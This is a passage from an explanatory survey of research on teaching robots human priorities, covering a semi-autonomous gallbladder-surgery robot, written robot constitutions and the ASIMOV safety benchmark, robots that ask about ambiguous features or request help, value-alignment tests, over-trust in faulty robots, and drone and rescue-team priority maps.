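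### A surgical robot that issues its own corrections

Surgery makes the same design much riskier, because a robot cannot retry a cut. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted two-level control to part of a gallbladder removal. The robot works on two tubes, usually the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. It places three clips on each tube and then cuts it. This takes 17 steps, including the first grasp and the return movements.

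The high-level model processes the latest camera images every three seconds and outputs the next surgical step, a possible correction, and a flag indicating whether a correction is needed. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". Otherwise it receives the surgical step. A person can also speak to the robot. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) gives the examples "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left", and says that the robot learns from this feedback.

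*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which includes over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs. About 5,155 are recovery demonstrations, in which the operator deliberately misplaced the instruments and then corrected them. The two operators were research assistants, not surgeons, and a surgical resident had trained them. One of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations, so the robot may have learned that person's habits along with the procedure.

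The robot then operated on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed every step on all eight without a person correcting it or taking over, though people still reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the accuracy of the high-level model's three outputs:

| Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next surgical step | 97% |
| Whether a correction is needed | 95% |
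| Which of 18 corrective movements to make | 70% |

The robot can succeed despite these errors because it makes a new decision every three seconds. At 97% accuracy, about three of the 100 decisions it makes in five minutes would name the wrong surgical step. Many of these errors do no lasting harm if the next decision reverses them before the robot has clipped or cut anything. In one video on the *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the high-level model redirects it to one.

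Eight successful operations are strong evidence that the method can work, but they are consistent with a wide range of failure rates. A robot with a true success rate of only 69% would still complete eight operations in a row about 5% of the time. The trial also provides no direct evidence on how well the robot follows a surgeon's corrections during an operation, because nobody had to correct it.

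A surgeon may need to tell the robot that a patient bleeds easily and that it should accept a slower operation to reduce the risk. The robot's commands can't express this because they name only surgical steps and small movements, such as moving an arm left. To act on this explanation, the high-level model would need to take it as input and choose different steps or movements because of it, as Hi Robot does when told about an allergy.

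The organs were outside the body, so the test did not include breathing or real bleeding. The robot still worked when the researchers changed the starting position and added a blood-like dye, but dye changes only how the tissue looks. People had already separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue in the training organs. They also excluded about 10% of organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, although a surgeon's knowledge would be most useful in those cases. According to ITC.ua, the robot's cameras were also too bulky to fit through the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

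The robot moved more smoothly than the one surgeon the researchers compared it with, but took about 41% longer. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the roboticist Axel Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that they could step in if necessary. He said the next stage would be tests on live pigs, with a surgeon always supervising. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that most commercial surgical robots are still classed as having no autonomy.

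### Written constitutions

A correction can also be saved as a written rule, which a robot can use without retraining and a person can later read or delete. A robot constitution is a list of such rules in ordinary language that a model reads before each request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested this method at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

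The model receives a constitution, an image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, someone tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model finds a violation, cites the rule about potential hazards and suggests turning off the stove first. The citation explains the robot's decision to the person teaching it and shows them which rule to edit if the decision is wrong.

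General rules can have absurd results in cases their author did not consider. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that took it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The researchers use a language model to look for such cases automatically:

1. The model imagines a situation in which following the rule would be wrong.
2. It amends the rule to handle that situation.
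3. It repeats the process until it can find no further problem.

Amending Asimov's law to include minimising harm allows surgery. Amendments generally make the rules broader and wordier. One generated constitution matched people's judgments 68.7% of the time before amendment and 80.6% afterwards.

The researchers also generate new rules from individual cases. A model takes a photo of an ordinary room, adds a danger such as a chainsaw, and writes a rule that would prevent an accident. Another step combines many such rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with the ones already chosen. The same process could start from corrections that people give a robot at work. A hundred remarks about hot pans, wet floors and loose cables could become a page of rules that a supervisor checks before the robot uses them. The experiments did not try this, and summarising could remove the details that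 made a correction useful, for example by reducing "The third-floor corridor is weak until the engineers prop it up" to "avoid hazards".

The generated rules have this problem. Some are so general that the model has to decide how they apply, such as "I should avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans." Breaking down a door may distress the person behind it and also save their life. Others are too specific for some jobs. "I should avoid contact with obstacles in my path" is sensible in an office but would stop a rescue robot from pushing rubble aside. A plain list, unlike a rulebook, also has no formal order for settling conflicts between rules unless someone writes one into the text.

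Short constitutions rely more on the model's own judgment. When the researchers told a model to treat good as bad and bad as good, long and detailed constitutions made it more resistant to this instruction. The researchers recommend reviewing and editing any constitution for the place where the robot will work. A factory might require robots to freeze when someone comes near, whereas a hospital robot has to work close to people.

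### Scoring a robot's judgment

Sermanet and colleagues also released ASIMOV, a set of tests for how well a model judges dangerous or undesirable instructions. Some questions use edited photos of homes and offices, and others come from reports of injuries treated in about 100 American hospitals. In one of these, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway before students change classes, and the model must judge whether it is undesirable to leave without putting up warning signs.

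People label the instructions as desirable or undesirable, and the score is the share of cases in which the model agrees with them. The best combination of model and generated constitution scored 84.3%, ahead of human-written constitutions and models with no constitution. The score weights needless refusals and dangerous approvals equally, so two robots with the same score could pose very different risks.

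These results come from early 2025. Newer models are much stronger, and the tests have changed too. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which includes videos of developing accidents and rules specific to a robot's body. In one test, a robot can carry 10 kilograms per arm and must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms. To apply that rule, the model has to estimate each object's weight from a picture, so even a model that can state the rule correctly can break it by misjudging a weight.

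*ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots in the workplace, lists three weaknesses that ASIMOV-2.0 found. Models understood danger better from text than from video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, and small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in data centres. The last weakness would matter wherever a robot has no network connection.

Judging an instruction correctly is also easier than acting safely. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, notes that a single action can immediately change the risks a robot faces. Many tests also reset the scene after each attempt, so they don't show whether a robot can recover from problems it has caused.

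Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* argues that such tests are necessary but do not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A model with a perfect score would treat weak floors as dangerous, but the firefighter would still have to tell it which floor is weak.

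## Finding and checking gaps in what the robot learned

A teacher can leave out a priority without noticing. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee across a desk may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at whatever distance is convenient. The robot may be unable to tell this oversight from indifference to the laptop. Merker and colleagues built Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method robots can use to find features whose importance is unclear, such as distance from the laptop, and ask the person about them.

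### Measuring what varies

ASQ relies on the fact that people control what they pay attention to. If someone is trying to keep the cup upright, its tilt will be similar in every demonstration, whereas a feature they ignore can take almost any value. The robot measures this with the variance:

variance = sum of (value − average value)² ÷ (number of demonstrations − 1)

Here are four invented demonstrations:

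| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop (cm) | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 333 |
| Tilt of the cup (degrees) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

The robot can't compare the two variances directly, because the features have different units and some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators who cared about every possible combination of features. They recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator cared about it and when they didn't. Suppose those records give the following likelihoods:

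| What the robot observed | Likelihood if the person attended to the feature | Likelihood if they neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance with a variance of 333 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cup tilt with a variance of 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Of the two features, the person may have neglected only the laptop, only the tilt, both, or neither. For "only the laptop", the robot multiplies 0.10 by 0.12 to get 0.012. The products for all four cases add up to 0.018, so if the cases seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 67% chance that the person neglected only the laptop. The robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

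Irrelevant features also vary widely, so ASQ first uses a language model to pick out the features a typical person would care about. In one test, the model had to exclude an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen. This spares the person pointless questions, but the robot would probably never ask about something that matters to that person and not to most people, such as a bowl that belonged to their grandmother.

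The test looks for high variance, so it can also miss a feature that hardly varies. If the laptop stands in the far corner during every demonstration, the robot may mistake the steady distance for a deliberate choice, as it would with a habitual detour. The test therefore won't reliably find gaps caused by limited training situations, a cause that Merker and colleagues mention.

### Learning from the new demonstrations

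The new demonstrations usually have the opposite gap. Someone thinking about the laptop may let the cup tilt, but the robot shouldn't conclude that spills are fine. ASQ handles this with each feature's attention parameter, β. For the original demonstrations, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and for the new ones this is reversed.

β controls how strongly the original demonstrations affect what the robot learns about the laptop. Suppose two paths are identical except that one passes the laptop one unit further away, and the person takes the path nearer the laptop. If β is 1, someone whose weight on distance is 2 would do this only 12% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who is indifferent, so an indifferent person is about four times as likely to make this choice. If β is 0.05, the figures are 47.5% and 50%, so the original demonstrations barely affect what the robot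 learns about the laptop, and the new ones largely determine it.

In simulations, a person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one of four features, and then up to five more. The robot learned better when ASQ chose which feature to ask about than when the choice was random. The robot had little to gain when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway.

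### What happened with real teachers

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person worked with it in three ways, which differed in what the robot did before asking for demonstrations. Normalised reward runs from 0 for the worst available paths to 1 for the best.

| Before asking, the robot | Mean change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
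| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The improvement is about 2% of the full range, and in the other two conditions the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse. However, the robot used separate β values only when it had named the feature. Without them, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues used separate β values in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly, although the explanation condition still did slightly better.

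The robot's explanation gave it a good reason to assume that people were attending to the laptop, but the study does not show that the explanation made people's demonstrations more useful without that assumption. Merker and colleagues argue that the assumption is justified only after an explanation, and the participants' accounts support them. After an explanation, nearly everyone reported emphasising the named feature, but after watching the robot's path, they often picked the wrong feature.

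The conditions were favourable in two ways. The experimenters decided which feature the robot was missing, so its explanation always named the right one, and the study didn't test whether ASQ can find the gaps a real person leaves. They also told participants about all four objectives at the start and reminded them before each condition, so participants didn't have to recall an omitted priority on their own. A firefighter who forgot to tell the robot about weak floors would have to remember without being reminded.

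People may not know what to demonstrate when the robot only names a feature. When it asked about the laptop, some participants showed it how to work at a safe distance, which brought the arm closer to the laptop than before, and others kept the arm as far away as they could. If the robot learned from both kinds of demonstration, it would have to average them. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

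Participants found the three conditions about equally demanding. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked seeing the path said it let them make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which suggests that a robot could usefully show its path and give an explanation.

### Kinds of question

Asking for a demonstration is only one option. Merker and colleagues cite a distinction by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz between label, demonstration and feature questions:

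| Kind of question | Example | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Is this path all right?" | Which features made it right or wrong |
| Demonstration | "Show me how to get past the laptop." | Which details the person intended |
| Feature | "Does distance from the laptop matter?" | How much it matters, and when |

The scouts in the exploration game asked label questions when they proposed routes. ASQ names a feature and then asks for a demonstration without first checking that the feature matters. Merker and colleagues suggest adding that check. In their study, a person who answered "no" would have avoided giving three demonstrations of about 16 seconds each.

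A robot can also offer a choice of answers. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot searches a building while a human teammate watches the road outside. When someone approaches, the robot asks the teammate to check its judgments of whether that person is dangerous and whether they are trying to enter. If the teammate says a judgment is wrong, the robot lists three alternatives. Choosing from a list is quick, but the experimenters made sure that one alternative was always correct. A robot in the field could easily leave out the right answer, especially if the teammate's reason involves a feature that the robot doesn't represent.

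The 32 participants worked with either a robot that simply accepted corrections or one that said whether it agreed. Traffic affected their performance more than the robot's style did. Asking at a quiet moment may therefore improve people's answers more than changing how the robot responds.

### Deciding when to interrupt

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. In the earlier choice between search plans, the robot switches from plan A to plan B when the risk weight drops below −2. If it is unsure whether the weight is −1 or −1.5, it doesn't need to ask, because it will choose plan A either way. If −1 and −3 are equally likely, each plan has a 50% chance of being the wrong choice, and the wrong plan scores 2 points lower than the right one. Asking therefore gains 1 point on average. If the same choice will come up on ten floors, the average gain is 10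 points, so the robot should ask early.

The robot also has to consider whether the person can help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, studied robots that explore difficult terrain while a remote operator supervises. An operator can help a stuck robot by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. The researchers compared four ways of deciding when to alert the operator:

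1. A threshold rule sends an alert when the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10.
2. A score rule sends one when the robot predicts that it will make little progress alone but more with help.
3. A bandit rule uses past data to estimate the immediate benefit of asking, and adds a bonus for options it is unsure about.
4. A learned policy also considers what is likely to happen later in the mission.

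The learned policy was trained on recordings of 134 simulated missions. It earned 6 to 11 points for an alert that led to useful help and 1 point for ordinary progress. It lost a point if it sent an alert, got no help and made progress anyway.

In simulation, the learned policy explored the most ground with both novice and expert helpers:

| Rule | Area explored with novice help (m²) | Area explored with expert help (m²) |
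|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 190 | 199 |
| Score | 205 | 219 |
| Bandit | 206 | 224 |
| Learned policy | 217 | 232 |

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot, using software from the same underground search team as the Brisbane trials. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one with no alerts, one with the threshold rule and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had correctly identified objects in its camera images.

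| | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Alerts lowered the workload even though they interrupted people. Participants said that without alerts they had to keep checking on the robot while doing the other task. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more with the learned policy. The outdoor test left out the score and bandit rules, which had come closest to the learned policy in simulation, so it shows only that the policy beat a simple threshold.

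These robots asked where to drive, and the operator could usually see within seconds whether the answer had helped. The answer to a question about priorities may not help until the next time two goals conflict. A robot that used the same reward, which counts newly explored ground, to learn when to ask would probably ask too few questions about priorities. The robot could hold these questions until a pause in the work, unless it had to make a high-stakes choice before then.

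### Showing the teacher what the robot learned

A robot can ask good questions and still draw the wrong conclusions from the answers, and people may not think to check. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which people guided a robot through a congested area. Most answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked it any, because they thought they could tell its state from its performance. A robot may therefore need to show what it has learned without being asked.

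Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide the ways a robot can explain its reward function into two groups. The robot can describe its features and weights by listing them all, showing only the most important ones, or combining several into a broader idea such as "safety". Or it can show behaviour, such as the best and worst paths according to its reward function, or what it would do in situations where a mistake would have serious consequences. It can also break down the score of an action, for example by showing that plan B earns 10 points for victims and loses 4 for time and 3 for risk.

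A list of weights can be accurate and still mislead someone. A firefighter could read the robot's original weights in the search example without realising how much risk the robot would accept to check one more victim. Showing the robot's choice would make this obvious, but the firefighter would then have to guess the reason. The participants who watched the robot arm often guessed wrong. Sanneman and Shah expected weights to work better for simple tasks with a few understandable features, and showing behaviour to work better for complex ones. They proposed an experiment to test this but reported no results.

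They also proposed four ways to test whether a person has understood a robot's reward function. The person can explain in their own words how the robot decides, pick its features from a list and give them weights, choose the path it would rate highest, or demonstrate the best path themselves. For the first two, the score measures how far the person's account overlaps with the truth:

score = items in both accounts ÷ items in either account

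The items are the features and the rankings between pairs of them. Suppose the robot ranks victims above risk and risk above time, which makes three features and three pairwise rankings. The firefighter thinks it ranks victims above risk and risk above battery charge. Both accounts include victims, risk and the ranking of victims above risk, so they share three of nine distinct items, for a score of 0.33. But the firefighter would still correctly predict any choice that depended only on victims and risk. A person can also name every feature correctly and still fail to predict a path, so it makes sense to test both people's descriptions of the robot's priorities and their predictions of its choices.

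A robot can also show its estimate of what the person currently wants. The display in Wright and colleagues' experiment showed the robot's current understanding of the person's goal, priority and potential loss. If a firefighter saw "Priority: speed" after asking for caution, they could correct the robot before it chose a route. All participants had this display, so the experiment could not measure whether it helped. The scout game provides better evidence, since players who read full explanations estimated the robots' weights more accurately.

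### A driver's test for robots

A teacher can also test the robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tried to design a test that would establish, with a few questions, whether any robot shares a person's priorities. They define a robot as aligned in a particular environment if every policy that is best under its own reward function is also best under the person's, even if the two functions have different weights.

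Each question asks the robot to choose between two plans. If the person prefers B to A, the robot's weights must satisfy

sum over all features of weight × (value in B − value in A) > 0

Compared with plan A, plan B checks one fewer victim, takes six fewer minutes and has two fewer units of risk. The firefighter's weights are 10, −1 and −3, so they prefer B. Here is how three robots would do on this question:

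| Weights on victims, minutes and risk | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −1, −3 | −10 + 6 + 6 = 2 | Passes |
| 10, −1, −1 | −10 + 6 + 2 = −2 | Fails |
| 8, −2, −1 | −8 + 12 + 2 = 6 | Passes |

The third robot passes because it puts a high weight on saving time. This would do no harm if it only ever had to choose between these two plans. But in another building, a route might save four minutes and add five units of risk. The robot would score that route as a gain of 8 − 5 = 3 points, while the firefighter would score it as a loss of 15 − 4 = 11. A good test therefore needs enough questions to cover all the choices that matter in the robot's environment.

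A test of the robot's priorities can be short, because many questions are redundant. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island must reach a goal square without entering the water. Two questions are enough, one to check that the robot would rather go to the goal than keep wandering over dry land, and one to check that it prefers dry land to water.

Brown and colleagues proved that such a test can establish exact alignment under certain assumptions. The tester must know their own reward function. The robot must always choose what its reward function rates highest, and that function must be a weighted sum of the same features as the tester's. The tester must also be able to find out the robot's weights, the rewards or long-term values it assigns to situations, or its preferences between whole paths.

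Asking only what the robot would do in particular situations can't give this guarantee, because a robot that sometimes chooses at random might answer correctly during the test and act differently later. Some tests of this kind were still very accurate in simulated grids, so they can be useful when a robot's reward function is hidden.

Most people can't write down their reward function. Instead, they can choose the path they prefer in each of several pairs, and a program builds a test from their choices. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time. That may be accurate enough for deciding which robots to examine further, but it is too unreliable for deciding whether to send one into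 a fire.

Brown and colleagues also proved that two test environments can be enough to check approximate alignment across infinitely many others that share the same situations and reward function. The tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, so nobody could run this test in a real building.

Robots run by large neural models may not meet the assumptions. A high-level model might correctly choose the safer path when tested, while the low-level policy still steers the robot too close to the edge. A test also can't reveal a priority the tester has forgotten. If the firefighter never thinks about weak floors, neither their preferences nor the test questions built from them will cover that danger, and the robot can pass without having learned about it.

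### Deferring to a robot that has failed

All these checks depend on people being willing to act on the faults they find. In *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, the Korean journalist 홍 (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment with about 300 students at the University of California, Merced. A robot guide went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. When a simulated fire or shooting then began, the robot told participants to follow it. Although they could have reached an exit or a hiding place, 59% followed it towards the danger (69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a non-humanoid one). When the robot switched off instead, everyone escaped or hid.

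Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an earlier mock fire with a similar result. People followed a guide robot that had already proved unreliable, even after some of them had been told that it had broken down. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people do become more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes mistakes. But suspicion may not be enough to stop people from following a robot in an emergency, when they have little time to think.

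The students in Merced were following a robot guide, and nobody had asked them to teach or correct it. A firefighter with training and authority over the robot might well behave differently. Still, even a teacher who has watched a robot make mistakes may too easily accept its account of what it has learned. To guard against this, the teacher can write down the right answers to a few test choices before seeing the robot's answers.

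## Teaching search and scouting robots what to prioritise

A drone cannot search a whole mountain range for a missing hiker, so its operator has to tell it which places to prioritise. The operator may know that another team is already in the next valley, or that the hiker probably sheltered from last night's west wind. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes RINAO, a tablet program that turns a few sketches, statements and points into a map of the operator's priorities. A planner can then use the map to choose a route.

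### What the operator tells the drone

RINAO starts with public map data on six features: roads, trails, buildings, tree cover, bodies of water, and the streams and gullies that carry water downhill. The operator can then give three kinds of input:

- A statement about a place. The operator draws an outline, names it, and completes a sentence from menus, such as "Go west of the meadow" or "Don't go inside the meadow".
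- A priority. The operator marks a map feature or a drawn area as especially important.
- A point. The operator taps a location that the drone should visit or avoid.

Each statement adds a feature to the robot's list, so the engineers don't have to foresee the meadow. But the vocabulary has only eight compass directions and the words "inside", "near" and "outside", and it cannot express order or time, as in "Check the meadow before dark".

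### From a sketch to a map of value

The program divides the landscape into square cells and measures every feature in each one. For map features such as trails, the value depends on distance:

feature value = exp(−distance ÷ cell width)

With cells 100 metres wide, a cell on a trail gets 1, a cell 100 metres away gets 0.37 and a cell 300 metres away gets 0.05. For a statement, each cell's value is the probability that the statement's words describe it. A cell due west of the meadow might get 0.9 for "west of the meadow", and a cell to the south-west might get less. The program then scores each cell by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results, like the reward functions described earlier.

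It finds the weights in four steps:

1. It gives each weight a starting estimate and a margin of uncertainty. Map features start at 0 with a wide margin, features from statements start at 1.5 with a narrower one, and priorities start at 6 with the narrowest.
2. It treats each point as evidence about the weights. The higher a cell's score, the more likely the operator is to mark it as a place to visit.
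3. It searches for the weights that best fit both the starting estimates and the points, and estimates how uncertain each weight still is.
4. It scores every cell and draws circles on the map, with larger circles on more valuable cells.

Suppose the operator makes trails a priority and says "Go west of the meadow", but hasn't yet added any points. These invented cells would get the following scores:

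| Cell | Trail value | "West of the meadow" value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a trail south of the meadow | 1 | 0.1 | (6 × 1) + (1.5 × 0.1) = 6.15 |
| West of the meadow, 300 m from a trail | 0.05 | 0.9 | (6 × 0.05) + (1.5 × 0.9) = 1.65 |

The drone would favour the trail. If the operator had meant the area west of the meadow to matter more, they would see the mistake in the circles and could make that area a priority too or add points there.

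People also tap the wrong place, so the program assumes that 10% of points mean the opposite of what they say:

P(visit) = 0.9 × L + 0.1 × (1 − L), where L = exp(score) ÷ (1 + exp(score))

A person might place a point to avoid on a cell whose only feature is a trail. Someone who never slips would do this about 0.25% of the time if the trail weight were 6 and 50% of the time if it were 0, so the point would favour a weight of 0 by about 200 to 1. Allowing for slips reduces that ratio to about 5 to 1, so one stray tap cannot easily overturn a stated priority.

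The finished map can be added to whatever reward a planner already uses. For their tests, Ray and colleagues wrote a simple planner that moves through the map and collects each cell's value the first time it enters that cell.

The map does not record why a cell is valuable. An operator may lower the value of the northern valley because another team is searching it, or because the hiker is unlikely to be there. If the other team leaves, only the first reason stops applying, and the operator has to change the map by hand. RINAO also doesn't carry preferences over between calculations, so the operator's current inputs determine the whole map.

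In the calculation, a no-fly area is a high-priority instruction to stay outside it. This instruction is a strong weight, but competing goals with enough value could outweigh it. A real aircraft should therefore also have a hard limit.

### How well the map matched the operators

Ten people with a median of 13.5 years of public-safety experience tested RINAO. All had completed basic training and had either qualified as drone pilots or taken a course in managing searches. They read a realistic scenario about a backpacker overdue in the Colorado mountains, then planned a quick search of one valley within an area of about 39 square kilometres. They taught the program their own priorities, but the drone routes were only simulated.

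Participants used it in very different ways. One gave a single statement, two priorities and six points, while another gave nine statements, ten priorities and 190 points. To keep the drone out of the northern valley, where another team was working, one participant drew a no-fly area over it and another wrote "Don't go inside". Several others told the drone to go inside the southern valley instead. Two participants found it confusing to have so many ways to give the same instruction.

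For comparison, Ray and colleagues used a standard inverse reinforcement learning method from 2004. It used the same features, including the drawn ones, but learned their weights from flight paths participants sketched. To measure how well each method captured the participant's priorities, they adapted the four tests Sanneman and Shah devised for reward functions and added a fifth, in which participants rated 21 locations.

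| Test | RINAO | Learning from flight paths |
|---|---|---|
| Features and rankings the person wrote down (1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Features and rankings the person chose from a list (1 is perfect) | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Value of the person's own path compared with the planner's best (1 is perfect) | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Agreement about which of two paths is better (1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Error in rating locations (0 is perfect) | 0.025 | 0.062 |

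RINAO did at least as well as the other method on every test, but neither matched the operators' priorities closely. Agreement of 57% on pairs of paths is not far above chance. When participants wrote down what mattered to them, many listed peaks and ridges, which the program had no data on.

RINAO's clearest lead was in rating locations, but that result needs some caution. The test divides each squared error by the method's own uncertainty about the location, so a method with greater uncertainty gets a lower error for the same mistake. Ray and colleagues themselves suggest that the gap may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty.

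The savings in effort are more convincing. RINAO needed 1.6% as many map points as the other method and calculated the weights in 1.7 seconds rather than 14. Participants also struggled to draw flight paths, because searchers usually adjust their route to the terrain as they go. One said that RINAO "lets me be more of a searcher than a pilot". Participants gave it a usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 is about average, but their confidence in using it was the lowest-rated item. Most had practised for less than an hour.

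### Giving spoken priorities to a team of robots

RINAO's operator has to choose words from menus, whereas Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, aim to let responders speak freely to a whole team of robots. They point out that most rescue robots cannot use remarks that responders make all the time, such as "avoid areas with chemical leakage".

In their system, a language model turns the operator's words into a structured description of the hazards, goals and priorities. The system stores the priorities as a list of weighted constraints, covering, for example, how dangerous a hazard is or how urgently a victim needs help. A high-level controller combines this list with what the robots have observed and picks a strategy, such as scouting, searching for victims or avoiding hazards. Each robot then uses a learned policy to carry out that strategy. All the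 robots read from and write to a shared record, so when a drone spots a hazard, the ground robots can avoid it.

One test instruction was to put victims near a collapsed factory first, avoid a chemical spill to the north and send drones ahead to map escape routes. It contains a priority, a fact about the spill's location, a rule to avoid the spill and part of a procedure. The system stores the rule as a weight, so the rule has the same weakness as RINAO's no-fly areas.

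Ravanbakhsh and Moradi tested two drones and two ground robots in a two-dimensional simulation of a disaster site. They trained each version of the system 20 times, with 2,000 simulated missions per run. They used no real robots and report no human participants. The instructions changed what the robots did during a mission, but nobody taught them a lasting priority.

| | With language | Same design without language |
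|---|---|---|
| High-level goals that matched the operator's intent | Nearly 90% | About 60% |
| Missions in which the robots kept out of marked hazards | Just over 70% | About 55% |
| New instructions followed by a prompt change of strategy | 70–72% | About 50% |
| Victims rescued | 88–92% | 65–70% |

The team did not adapt promptly to more than a quarter of new instructions, although the paper's summary describes its adaptation as immediate. When it did adapt, it usually took one or two decisions. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because the version without language also changed strategy about half the time, although it could not understand the instructions. In nearly three missions out of ten, robots that had been told about the hazards still entered one, so a firefighter could not rely on such a team to stay out of a chemical spill.

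It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from understanding language well. The comparison robots never received the operator's information in any form, so a few buttons on a map might have produced a similar gain. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi also list a comparison with a language model that plans for the whole team without reinforcement learning, but they give no results for it. Removing the language component reduced overall performance to about 62% of the full system's, and removing the shared record reduced it to about 55%. Passing information between the robots therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as understanding the operator.

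### When the robot adapts to its partner

Operators can also teach a robot without meaning to, through the choices they make while working with it, as in the armoured-vehicle task used by Bhat and colleagues. In the version with human participants, a soldier in a computer game searches 40 sites for gunmen. A drone estimates the danger at each site, and a robot adviser recommends whether to send the armoured vehicle in first. Waiting for the vehicle takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses five points of health.

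The adviser has to work out how much its partner values health compared with time. People sometimes follow advice just because they trust the adviser, so it uses this model:

P(follow the advice) = trust + (1 − trust) × P(would have chosen it anyway)

Suppose trust is 0.8 and the adviser recommends the vehicle. A cautious person would have chosen it anyway 90% of the time, and a hurried person 20% of the time.

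| | Cautious person | Hurried person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | 98% | 84% |
| Refuses it | 2% | 16% |

If the two kinds of person seemed equally likely beforehand, a refusal lowers the chance that the person is cautious from 50% to 11%, while following the advice raises it only to 54%. An adviser that people trust therefore learns much more from their occasional refusals than from their agreement.

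In simulations, Bhat and colleagues paired advisers and people with different weights. The mismatch did little harm to trust when 30% of sites held a threat, but much more when 70% did. Even with matching weights, trust was generally low when both partners were extremely cautious, because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its result. Sending the vehicle to a site with a 30% chance of a gunman may be sensible, but the person sees only a needless delay seven times out of ten.

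### Why a good starting estimate left little to learn

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested three robot advisers with human partners. The first never learned its partner's weights. The second learned them and used them to predict the person's behaviour, but based its advice on its own weights. The third learned them and adopted them as its own. Each participant did one mission with each adviser, in varying order, and reported their trust after every site.

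The participants were all students at the University of Michigan, and the adviser and vehicle existed only in the game. The participants were not trying to teach the adviser. Unlike the commanders in the scout game, they had no assigned priorities, so there was no correct answer to compare with the learned weights.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the advisers started from an informed estimate, which the researchers had calculated from the choices of similar students in an earlier study. This estimate leaned towards protecting health. In the second, with 24 students, the advisers started from a flat estimate that treated every balance between health and time as equally likely. The table leaves out the adviser that learned but kept its own weights, because its results were close to those of the adviser that never learned.

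| | Informed start, never learns | Informed start, adapts | Flat start, never learns | Flat start, adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

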